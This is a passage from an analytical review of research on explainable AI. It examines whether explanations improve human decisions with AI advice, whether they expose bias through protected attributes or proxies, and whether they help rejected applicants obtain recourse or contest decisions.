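| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
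| – example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

(The indented rows all compare explained advice with AI advice alone.)

A standardised effect is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' accuracy varies. Multiplying the effect by a typical standard deviation converts it back into a difference in accuracy. In the used-car experiment the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in every 100, with an interval from almost none to about two. By the same conversion, people using an AI that explains its advice make about six more correct decisions per 100 than people with no help, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanation. The same effect would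 mean more additional correct decisions in a task where people's accuracy varies more.

Even one extra decision per 100 may be an overestimate. In the 17 studies at low risk of bias, the effect of adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The four high-risk studies reported much larger benefits, and without them the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. Haag rated studies as riskier when, for example, they gave too little information about how they assigned people to groups or excluded many participants from the analysis.

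The type of explanation made no significant difference. Attributions were the only type with a significant benefit when considered separately, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals were so wide that either could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than attributions. Haag also found that a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies. Removing five of them left the average at 0.10.

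The meta-analysis pools overall accuracy, which is an important limitation for safe use. A small average gain could combine a larger gain when the AI's advice is right with a loss when it is wrong, so we need experiments that report the two cases separately.

### Experiments with professionals

Training and experience don't prevent overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

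The strongest evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in images of 200 circuit boards. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and about half of each group also saw a heat map showing where the system had detected possible defects or lesions.

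| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

(*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on normal cases and the accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion.)

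With explanations, the factory workers followed more of the correct advice and caught more errors. The radiologists also became more accurate, but they overrode less of the wrong advice. Radiologists with and without heat maps found the same share of the X-rays with lesions, 90.4 percent, so the heat maps reduced false alarms but didn't help find more disease. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites the radiologists' improvement as evidence that explanations help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but the factory workers' results support that claim much better.

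Both results about wrong advice depend on very few images. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the circuit boards and five of the X-rays, so errors on other images might have led to different results.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of explaining a diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

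Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses were little more accurate than those without AI. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With a plain diagnosis, the figure was 25 to 31 percent. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, but the gap is large. Many doctors would expect a list of alternatives to keep them from settling on one answer too early.

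Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. That is a fair reading if we compare it with the list. But radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument accepted 30 percent of wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw no real explanation. Part of their advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it gave a step-by-step argument and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. A statistical adjustment for this still favoured the step-by-step format. When the researchers instead kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. (That comparison also throws out many of the cases where the advice was most likely to matter.)

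Other recent medical experiments found small gains or none:

- Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that 76 dermatologists improved from 79.9 to 82.7 percent when an AI system explained its diagnoses. Of these, 34 improved and 20 got worse. They had already seen the same images with plain AI advice, so a second look may account for some of the gain.
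- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 percent with heat maps added, which was not a significant further improvement.
- Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. AI predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Explanations cut it to 14.3, which could be chance, and some clinicians did worse with them.

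In the ultrasound study, explanations made clinicians slightly more confident in their estimates but did not clearly improve their accuracy. A clinician who is more confident without being more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion. However, the clinicians seemed to know whether the explanations were helping, since those who called them helpful afterwards were generally those whose estimates had improved.

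### An experiment where examples helped

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had people talk through their decisions, which gives a better idea of how they use explanations. Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the rest guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with AI predictions, six of which were wrong. For half the cases, they saw a LIME explanation, shown as a bar chart or highlighted words. For the other half, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

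| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with AI and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With LIME explanations, participants followed more of the AI's correct advice but also more of its wrong advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When participants had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 43 percent of the time in the income task and 41 percent in the profession task. When the explanations showed similar cases instead, they kept it 50 percent of the time in the income task and 75 percent in the profession task.

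Similar cases helped even when the participant and the AI had both been wrong. Participants then reached the right answer in 29 percent of income cases and 21 percent of profession cases, compared with 4 and 9 percent with LIME. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* similarly found that when people without medical training read radiology reports, seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction could prompt them to correct their own wrong answer.

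Participants were especially suspicious when the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people. For example, there is good reason to doubt a prediction that an engineer has a high income if the AI predicted the same for two similar engineers who turned out to earn less. Participants also did more than copy the true answers for the similar people, since copying the answer from the nearest case would have given only 63 percent accuracy for income and 60 percent for profession.

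However, when the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, people accepted the correction somewhat less often with similar cases than with LIME. The sample was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. The experiment also did not test AI advice without an explanation, so it suggests that similar cases are better than LIME for these tasks, but not that they are better than advice alone. Earlier results were mixed, and at least one study found examples worse than attributions.

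### Why people accept explained mistakes

People may think a system is competent simply because it gives an explanation. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people associated being explainable with being trustworthy, without looking closely at the explanation's content. The used-car buyers who treated agreement between photos and specifications as proof made a similar mistake. But this can't account for everything, because the explanations in the ultrasound study had no significant effect on clinicians' trust in the model.

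Checking also takes effort. If an AI system is right 95 percent of the time and checking its advice properly takes three minutes, a doctor will spend about an hour checking for each error they find. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that people weigh this effort against deferring to the AI, and that many explanations are too much work to verify. Researchers have tried interfaces that force people to think before accepting advice. These can reduce overreliance but make the work more tiring.

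Thinking longer doesn't necessarily help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at keeping their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they were also more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was correct.

The account that best fits these experiments is that many explanations don't give people a way to check the answer. A heat map of a circuit board points to a place where a component may be missing, and the worker can look there and see whether it is. A radiologist checking for a lung lesion can look at the right place and still be unsure what the shadow is. An attribution helps even less with checking. Suppose the loan officer learns that a stable income added 35 points and a recent default subtracted 20. Even if those numbers describe the model perfectly, the officer can't tell from them whether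 20 points is the right penalty for a default, and has to know that already.

People who don't know the answer tend to defer to the AI. In Chen and colleagues' income task, participants with LIME explanations gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in eight cases. In five of them, the participant admitted having little sense of the answer and went with the AI.

Explanations can also pull attention away from the case itself. A participant in Chen and colleagues' study described scanning the coloured words in a biography instead of reading more of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected the same problem when people who could see a pricing formula failed to notice that an apartment was obviously odd. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors given a list of five diagnoses feel that it is complete and stop looking for a sixth.

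Some mistakes are impossible to catch from any explanation. For example, an AI system may predict that a borrower with an excellent record will repay a loan, but the borrower loses their job a month after getting it and defaults. Nothing in the application or the system's reasoning would have looked suspicious when the loan was approved.

### Do laboratory tasks understate the benefit?

Experiments may well understate how useful explanations are. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Someone who has never appraised a house or read an X-ray has little knowledge to check an explanation against, and faces few consequences for a mistake in an experiment. To address this objection, Senoner and colleagues had experts do tasks much like their normal work, and found far larger gains than the average in Haag's meta-analysis.

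Their own follow-up weakens the argument about expertise. When they gave the circuit-board task to people recruited online, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. This suggests that the task and the type of explanation mattered more than who did the task. *Raising the Stakes* also weakens the argument about stakes, because people with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice.

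A better objection is that most experiments are short. A doctor who sees the same system's explanations every day for a year might learn which ones accompany mistakes. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations after a decision to help people with later decisions, so the meta-analysis doesn't measure how much people learn this way. Spitzer and colleagues tested doctors at only one point in time and left field experiments in routine care to future work.

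Laboratory tests could also overstate how many errors people catch. The AI was wrong in 25 percent of the used-car cases and 37.5 percent of Chen and colleagues' cases, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The Siemens system was wrong about only 2.5 percent of the boards. At that rate, a hospital or factory would need to record about 2,000 decisions to see how its staff respond to 50 mistakes.

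## Can explanations reveal or reduce unfair decisions?

A loan officer can sometimes spot a wrong prediction from a single application. Unfairness between groups is harder to spot because each refusal may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions. Explanations can expose a model that openly uses a protected attribute, but they are much worse at exposing proxies for one. In experiments, explanations have changed how often people override an AI system without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

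### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues sorted the statements they had collected from the literature into seven claims. According to these, explanations can:

1. make AI fair, in a sense that the articles leave open
2. let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion
3. show where a violation of such a criterion comes from
4. help people reduce the violation
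5. help people judge for themselves whether a model is fair
6. make people feel that decisions are fairer
7. let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice.

Explaining an AI system's decisions does not guarantee that they are fair, because a model that everyone understands can still be unfair. Auditors can also measure group fairness without explanations by counting decisions, as ProPublica did.

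The claims about measuring and reducing unfairness are more specific, but often rely on a shaky inference. Some articles treat a low attribution for sex or ethnicity as a guarantee that the model approves each group at the same rate. Deck and colleagues reply that a low attribution is not sufficient for group fairness, because the model may use a proxy for the protected attribute, and not necessary, because a model sometimes needs that attribute to treat people fairly.

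Suppose some students can afford to retake an entrance exam until they do well, and others can't. The same score then means different things for the two groups, and a model that knows which group a student belongs to may predict success at college more accurately for both. Deleting that input could hurt the students who sat the exam only once, even though an explanation that attributes predictions to group membership would look like evidence of discrimination. Similarly, the language of hate speech varies with the group it targets, so a detector that ignores these differences may work well only for the most common target.

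### Why an explanation can miss a proxy

The loan model with three yes/no inputs approves only applicants with a stable income, no recent default and a long residence. Suppose that creditworthy applicants, those with a stable income and no recent default, reliably repay however long they have lived at their address. Suppose also that 70 percent of creditworthy applicants born in the country have a long residence, but only 30 percent of creditworthy immigrants do.

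The lender therefore approves 70 percent of creditworthy native-born applicants and 30 percent of creditworthy immigrants. Since creditworthy applicants all repay, this gap is a large violation of equal opportunity.

If 100 creditworthy people from each group apply, the lender refuses 30 native-born applicants and 70 immigrants. All 100 refused applicants get the same explanations. With a typical approved applicant as the reference, SHAP gives −10 for residence and 0 for everything else. The counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a long residence. Both explanations are true, and neither includes birthplace, because the model doesn't have that information.

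The model would also pass a common test for discrimination, based on whether two people who differ only in the protected attribute get different decisions. Changing an applicant's place of birth would not change the decision, because place of birth is not an input.

The explanations do show that residence decided all 100 refusals. That could help someone who already suspects that residence is a proxy, but the suspicion has to come from knowing something about how immigrants live. To confirm it, an auditor needs to know where each applicant was born, and can then find the gap by counting approvals, without the explanations.

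### Explaining the gap instead of the decision

Explanations are more useful once someone has measured a gap and wants to know which inputs produce it, because the methods that divide up a score can also divide up a difference between groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a simple version based on permutation importance. A program calculates the gap, shuffles one input among all the applicants so that it no longer differs systematically between groups, and calculates the gap again. The contribution of input $j$ is

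$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj},$$

where $S$ is the original gap, $S_{kj}$ is the gap after the $k$-th shuffle of input $j$, and $K$ is the number of shuffles. $S$ can be a difference in approval rates, error rates or any other group statistic.

To see how this separates two causes, suppose incomes also differ between the groups. Among applicants without a recent default, 80 percent of the native-born and 60 percent of immigrants have a stable income. As before, 70 percent of the native-born and 30 percent of immigrants have a long residence. The groups are the same size, and income and residence are unrelated within each group.

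| Input shuffled | Native-born approved | Immigrants approved | Gap (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 18% | 38 | |
| Residence | 40% | 30% | 10 | 28 |
| Income | 49% | 21% | 28 | 10 |

Residence accounts for 28 of the 38 points and income for 10. Shapley's formula gives the same split if $v(S)$ is the gap that remains when only the inputs in $S$ keep their real values. With more complicated models, the two methods can give different splits, and only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the whole gap.

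The split depends on which kind of fairness the auditor measures. The table uses approval rates among everyone without a recent default. If the auditor looks only at creditworthy applicants, who all have a stable income, the gap is 40 points, and residence accounts for all of it. The calculation also doesn't show whether a contribution is justified. A lender might defend the 10 points from income because income predicts repayment, but would need evidence that residence does too to defend the 28 points from residence.

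Popoola and Sheppard are concerned with unfairness that comparing outcomes can miss. In their example, a lender approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but the model penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. This unequal treatment could matter as soon as the applicants' finances change. Popoola and Sheppard propose that people with the same relevant facts should get the same explanations, whatever their group.

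The loan model meets this standard perfectly if residence counts as a relevant fact, because the 100 refused applicants all got identical explanations, but it fails if residence isn't relevant. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant before the explanations can be evidence of fair treatment.

### Explanations can be less accurate for some groups

An explanation method may also describe the model more faithfully for one group than for another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this using models trained on four datasets, covering incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and re-offending. It measured how often the simple model behind each explanation gave the same yes/no answer as the real model.

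The gaps were largest when LIME explained a neural network. On the bar exam data, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average for all students. On the income data, agreement for men and women differed by about 21 points. The gaps were less than three points on the intensive care and re-offending data. The worst-served group was not always the smallest one.

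SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every input, because its attributions always add up to the model's output. But the test measures only whether the total is right, so the individual attributions could still be more misleading for one group. When the researchers limited SHAP to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short, it had gaps too.

This matters to anyone who uses explanations to judge whether a model is fair. Let $G_B$ be the real model's gap in approval rates between two groups, and $G_E$ the gap in the approvals that the explanations' simple models predict. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

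$$G_E - G_B = \bar{r}_1 - \bar{r}_2,$$

where $\bar{r}_1$ and $\bar{r}_2$ are the average amounts by which the explanations overestimate approvals in each group. Suppose the lender approves 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. If the explanations underestimate the first rate by 5 points and overestimate the second by 15, the reviewer sees approval rates of 65 and 45 percent, and a gap of 40 points looks like 20.

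Retraining LIME's simple models to give more weight to the cases they got wrong reduced the gaps in faithfulness between groups on three of the four datasets, but didn't remove them. Reporting faithfulness separately for each group is a practical precaution, since a good average can hide poor explanations for some people.

### Explanations that point to gender

Explanations could still help in individual cases if they prompted people to override biased advice. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and judged whether each one described a professor or a teacher. The task resembles a step in online recruiting, where software infers people's occupations to decide who sees a job advertisement.

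The AI was right about eight of the 14 biographies. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes, as it labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group of participants saw only the AI's advice. Two other groups also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that led to the advice. One group's explanations came from a model that used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other's came from a model that used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and pronouns. Both models gave the same advice on every biography, so these two groups differed only in the words they saw highlighted.

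Participants who saw gendered words in the AI's explanations rated it much less fair than those who saw job-related words (2.5 versus 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also overrode it more often. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at spotting wrong advice. Accuracy was 59.5 percent without explanations, 56.9 percent with job-related words and 58.0 percent with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance.

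Without explanations, participants mislabelled 41 percent of women professors as teachers, compared with 22 percent of men professors. Explanations based on gendered words cut that gap from about 19 percentage points to 10. Explanations based on job-related words widened it, because participants became less likely to question advice that a man was a professor.

The narrower gap is a gain for someone who cares about equal error rates, since women professors were mislabelled less often. But the gap narrowed because participants who distrusted the stereotyped advice rejected it whether it was right or wrong, which corrected some errors about women professors and mislabelled more men. A smaller gap doesn't require good judgement, since someone who ignored the biographies and tossed a coin would, on average, have no gap.

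The experiment also shows how easily a model can look fair. Both sets of explanations came from the models that produced the advice, and nobody had tampered with them. A recruiter who chose the model whose explanations featured job-related words would get the same stereotyped advice, but with higher fairness ratings and fewer overrides.

### When a proxy carries the bias

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) studied bias that came either directly from gender or through a proxy. The 350 participants predicted whether people would repay small loans on time. The loans were real, but the researchers assigned each borrower a gender so that women were more likely to pay late, then trained models on this data. One version of the model used gender, while the other used the borrower's university and counted a women's college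 against the applicant.

Each participant judged ten applications, five from women and five from men. The AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men. Goyal and colleagues measured *parity*, the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, which was 0.67 for the AI. Parity below 0.8 can count as evidence of discrimination in American law. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score.

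Participants who saw a bar for gender noticed the problem, and their fairness ratings were 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale. Yet they approved 13 percentage points fewer women than people who saw no chart. When the bias came through the university, the chart did not significantly change the fairness ratings, and participants approved 7 points fewer women. In both versions, explanations made decisions less equal and slightly more accurate, but the researchers had built the link between gender and late payment into the data, so following the bias increased measured accuracy.

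Participants' comments suggest this happened because people relied on their own impressions of a university when they had no explanations, but some adopted the model's assessment when they saw them. One participant who saw explanations wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Before a second round of ten applications, the researchers told everyone that the AI had approved women at about 65 percent of the rate for men. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges enroll mostly women. The table shows how parity changed.

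| Change | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | **−0.13** | **−0.10** |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bias and women's colleges disclosed, no explanations | | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | +0.09 | **+0.10** |
| Bias and women's colleges disclosed, with explanations | | **+0.16** |
| Explanations and full disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

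(Bold figures are statistically significant.)

Among people who already had explanations of the university model, disclosure raised the approval rate for women by up to 10 percentage points and left the rate for men about the same. The last row compares people who had both explanations and disclosure with people who had neither, which is the comparison that matters most to a lender deciding whether to introduce explanations. The group with both was not measurably fairer. Most of the benefit of disclosure came from undoing the harm that the explanations had caused.

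Everyone learned about the bias after the first round and before the second, so practice could account for part of the improvement. But people without explanations changed little, which suggests that practice alone had little effect. In every condition, participants' decisions were more equal than the AI's. Some people accepted the bias after learning about it, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

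Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on rental housing in which explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, even after they no longer saw its predictions. If that happens at work, a biased system may continue to influence staff for a while after it is switched off.

### Showing people how biased the AI is

Daish and colleagues displayed a model's bias directly, whereas a bar chart of one applicant's score leaves the reader to work out whether the model is biased. Their chart showed how far the AI's accuracy supposedly differed between Black and white people, and how much each input contributed. They tested it on 48 Americans, who decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had altered the profiles so that criminal history was unrelated to sex or ethnicity.

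Each participant made decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart, in varying order. The simulated advice was right exactly half the time. The charts came from a random number generator, so they contained no information about which advice to follow.

Accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's cases, and between Black and white people's cases, ignoring which group did better. These gaps were much smaller with the chart, and they conclude that fairness explanations reduced bias.

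However, participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and the chart. That leaves 4, 8 and 16 cases per group, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone with no bias who judges four men and four women could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, which is already a gap of 25 points. If an unbiased person has probability $p$ of judging any case correctly, and there are $n$ cases per group, the average gap is roughly

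$$\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{\pi n}},$$

so four times as many cases cut it in half.

The chance figures below are exact calculations for an unbiased participant who is right 60 percent of the time, with each decision independent of the others. They do not come from the paper.

| Average gap, in percentage points | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
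| Accuracy, Black and white people | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| **Accuracy, expected by chance** | **26.7** | **19.2** | **13.7** |
| False-negative rate, men and women | 36.6 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| False-negative rate, Black and white people | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| **False-negative rate, expected by chance** | **36.5** | **26.7** | **19.2** |

(A false negative here is a decision to grant parole to someone who reoffended. Only half the cases involve reoffenders, so these gaps rest on 2, 4 and 8 cases per group.)

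Chance alone would produce almost the same pattern. Some of the reported accuracy gaps are even smaller than the chance figures, probably because of sampling error and decisions that were not fully independent. These smaller gaps can't be a sign of reduced bias, because the chance figures already assume no bias.

The same problem also affects the finding that the chart made people's decisions to deny parole more accurate. On average, 63 percent of a participant's denials were correct with the chart and 45 percent without AI. But half the candidates in each condition had reoffended, and participants were right about 60 percent of all cases, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct, even without AI. The 45 percent figure comes from averaging each person's percentage, which may be based on only one or two denials.

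Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers before the experiment and found the resulting variability "non-significant", but they give no figures. They list the simulated advice, the single task and the use of American non-experts as limitations, but not the number of cases. Their reported results can't show whether the chart helped. They could test this by recalculating the gaps from the same number of cases in each condition, for example eight chosen at random from each participant's 16 or 32.

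### Professionals and discriminatory advice

All these participants were recruited online, and experienced staff might be better at resisting biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI, and were equally likely to follow either.

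Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55 percent. The professionals may not have deferred to the AI, since someone choosing between two options without looking at the advice would agree with it about half the time. An early summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) described the participants as having "largely ignored AI advice". Whether they deferred to the advice or ignored it, they did not single out the discriminatory advice for rejection. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of people's own biases. The experiment compared fair advice with discriminatory advice, so it is evidence about human oversight in general and not about the effect of explanations.

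A hiring experiment at the University of Washington appears to have found much more deference to AI. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* is apparently about the same experiment, and the rate in its headline is far above the European figure.

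Four of the five candidates were equally well qualified, which may help explain the difference. Choosing any of those four was not a mistake, so a participant who checked the advice against the candidates' qualifications would have found nothing wrong with it. The bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said researchers can almost never get real hiring data because it is so sensitive. Employers have that data, so they could check whether their own staff correct biased recommendations or follow them.

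## Do explanations help the person the decision is about?

A rejected applicant might use an explanation to get a better decision next time (recourse) or to get the past decision overturned (contestation). In experiments, explanations make people feel more fairly treated, but whether they help people get better decisions is much less certain. An explanation that reassures someone may also stop them from challenging a mistake.

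### Advice that people can use

Recourse advice usually comes from a counterfactual explanation. It is usable only if it describes a change that the person can make and that will have the promised effect. The institution also has to keep using a model in which that change improves the person's result.

Huang and Grote point out that some people can easily find a better-paid job while others would find it easier to study, so no single measure of how hard a change is suits everyone. They cite Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's argument that advice gives people real options only if it is varied enough to suit different budgets and time frames.

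Changing one input can also change others. For example, someone who moves house for a steady job may lose the points they had for living at the same address for a long time. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Huang and Grote summarize, therefore recommend searching for the easiest *action* that leads to approval, using a causal model that includes the action's side effects.

Good advice also makes the borrower more likely to repay, which is what the lender is trying to predict. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe recourse as changing both the decision and the facts, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. For example, the bank that subtracts twice an applicant's debts from their income, in thousands of dollars, requires a score of 30. Its applicant, who earned $45,000 and owed $10,000,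 would have passed with $2,500 less debt. If they pay off that amount, they are probably a safer borrower, but moving it into a relative's name raises their score just as much without making them more likely to repay. Once enough applicants move debts this way, recorded debts predict repayment less well, and the bank has a reason to change its formula.

Banks retrain their models regularly, which can make earlier advice out of date. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that they need $5,000 more income, and they come back a year later earning $50,000. By then the bank's model subtracts 2.4 times the debts, so they score 50 − 24 = 26 and the bank refuses them again. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) reports that Ferrario and Loi call such cases "unfortunate counterfactual events". Advice based on the smallest sufficient change makes these cases more likely, because it takes people only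 just past the threshold.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes searching for advice that will still work if the model changes. If the bank thinks its multiplier could rise as high as 2.4, it should tell the applicant to earn $9,000 more, since 54 − 24 = 30. This advice is safer, but the increase is $4,000 more than the current model requires. The paper also proves a limit on how much extra change the method's advice can require.

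How often advice fails depends on how much the model changes while people are acting on it, so one lender's failure rate is a poor guide to another's. Upadhyay and colleagues derived a minimum probability of failure for advice that ignores model updates, but their own lender's failure rate would be most useful to applicants. A lender can measure this by testing last year's advice on this year's model. It could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) warns that lenders who break such promises harm applicants and lose credibility. However, a lender who keeps them will sometimes make loans that its newer model would reject.

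Advice can fail even if the model never changes. If a bank has money for 100 loans and 300 rejected applicants follow its advice, it will have to refuse at least 200 of them again.

### Finding grounds to contest a decision

Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for the evidence of error needed to contest a decision. The evidence must show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it need not be enough to overturn the decision. They then ask whether counterfactuals meet this standard for several kinds of faulty decisions, assuming for simplicity that no human was involved in making them.

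Their main example of discrimination is the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and lost out on low-skill service jobs after scoring badly on personality tests. He needed a counterfactual explanation telling him that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his disorder caused the low score and made no difference to how well he could do the job. For an applicant who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white, the explanation alone may be enough to show discrimination.

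Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so an employer who has to supply only one can choose "if you had had another year of experience" and leave out one about race. Requiring the employer to give the main reason for the rejection wouldn't solve this, because race can tip a decision without being the main reason. The search also takes longer because combinations of characteristics have to be checked. A woman of color might still have been rejected if only her race or only her gender had been different, but hired if she had been a white man. For $k$ yes/no characteristics there are $2^k - 1$ combinations to check, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

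A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about someone unusual. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates as high-risk for chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be rated high-risk if he weren't vegan. This pattern is sensible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him argue this, but only if he already knows how diet, iron and his disorder are connected.

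A counterfactual exposes a wrong entry in someone's file only by luck. Suppose that, in the loan model with three yes/no inputs, our applicant's recent default belongs to someone else with the same name. Their only counterfactual, that the lender would have approved the loan without the default, points them to the error. But the bank's applicant whose debts were wrongly recorded was told about their income instead. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct, which doesn't depend on which counterfactual the lender gives.

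Counterfactual explanations can hide a badly chosen prediction target. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients with high predicted costs, treating cost as a measure of need. A very ill woman who rarely sees a doctor because she can't take time off work has low predicted costs, so she doesn't qualify. The hospital tells her that she would have qualified with three more appointments last year. Her record is correct, the explanation is faithful, and the model may predict costs very well. The hospital's mistake was to predict cost instead of need, and changing her inputs wouldn't reveal it because the model would only return another predicted cost.

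Huang and Grote mention a well-known real case in which health costs were a poor measure of health needs. They treat this kind of fault as a matter for reviewers of the whole system, not as grounds for an individual patient to contest a decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic about explanations. An explanation can conflict with common sense, for example when LIME shows that asking for a larger loan *raises* the chance of approval. They prove that even if common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near this applicant, and most models are wrong somewhere. They disagree with Huang and Grote less than this suggests, because they are looking for evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, not just to start a review. They also don't consider challenges to an institution's ethical standards, which excludes most complaints about discrimination.

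They accept three kinds of evidence:

- A wrong entry in the record, if correcting it would change the decision.
- Relevant facts that the model never considered, such as early drafts that show a student accused of cheating did the work.
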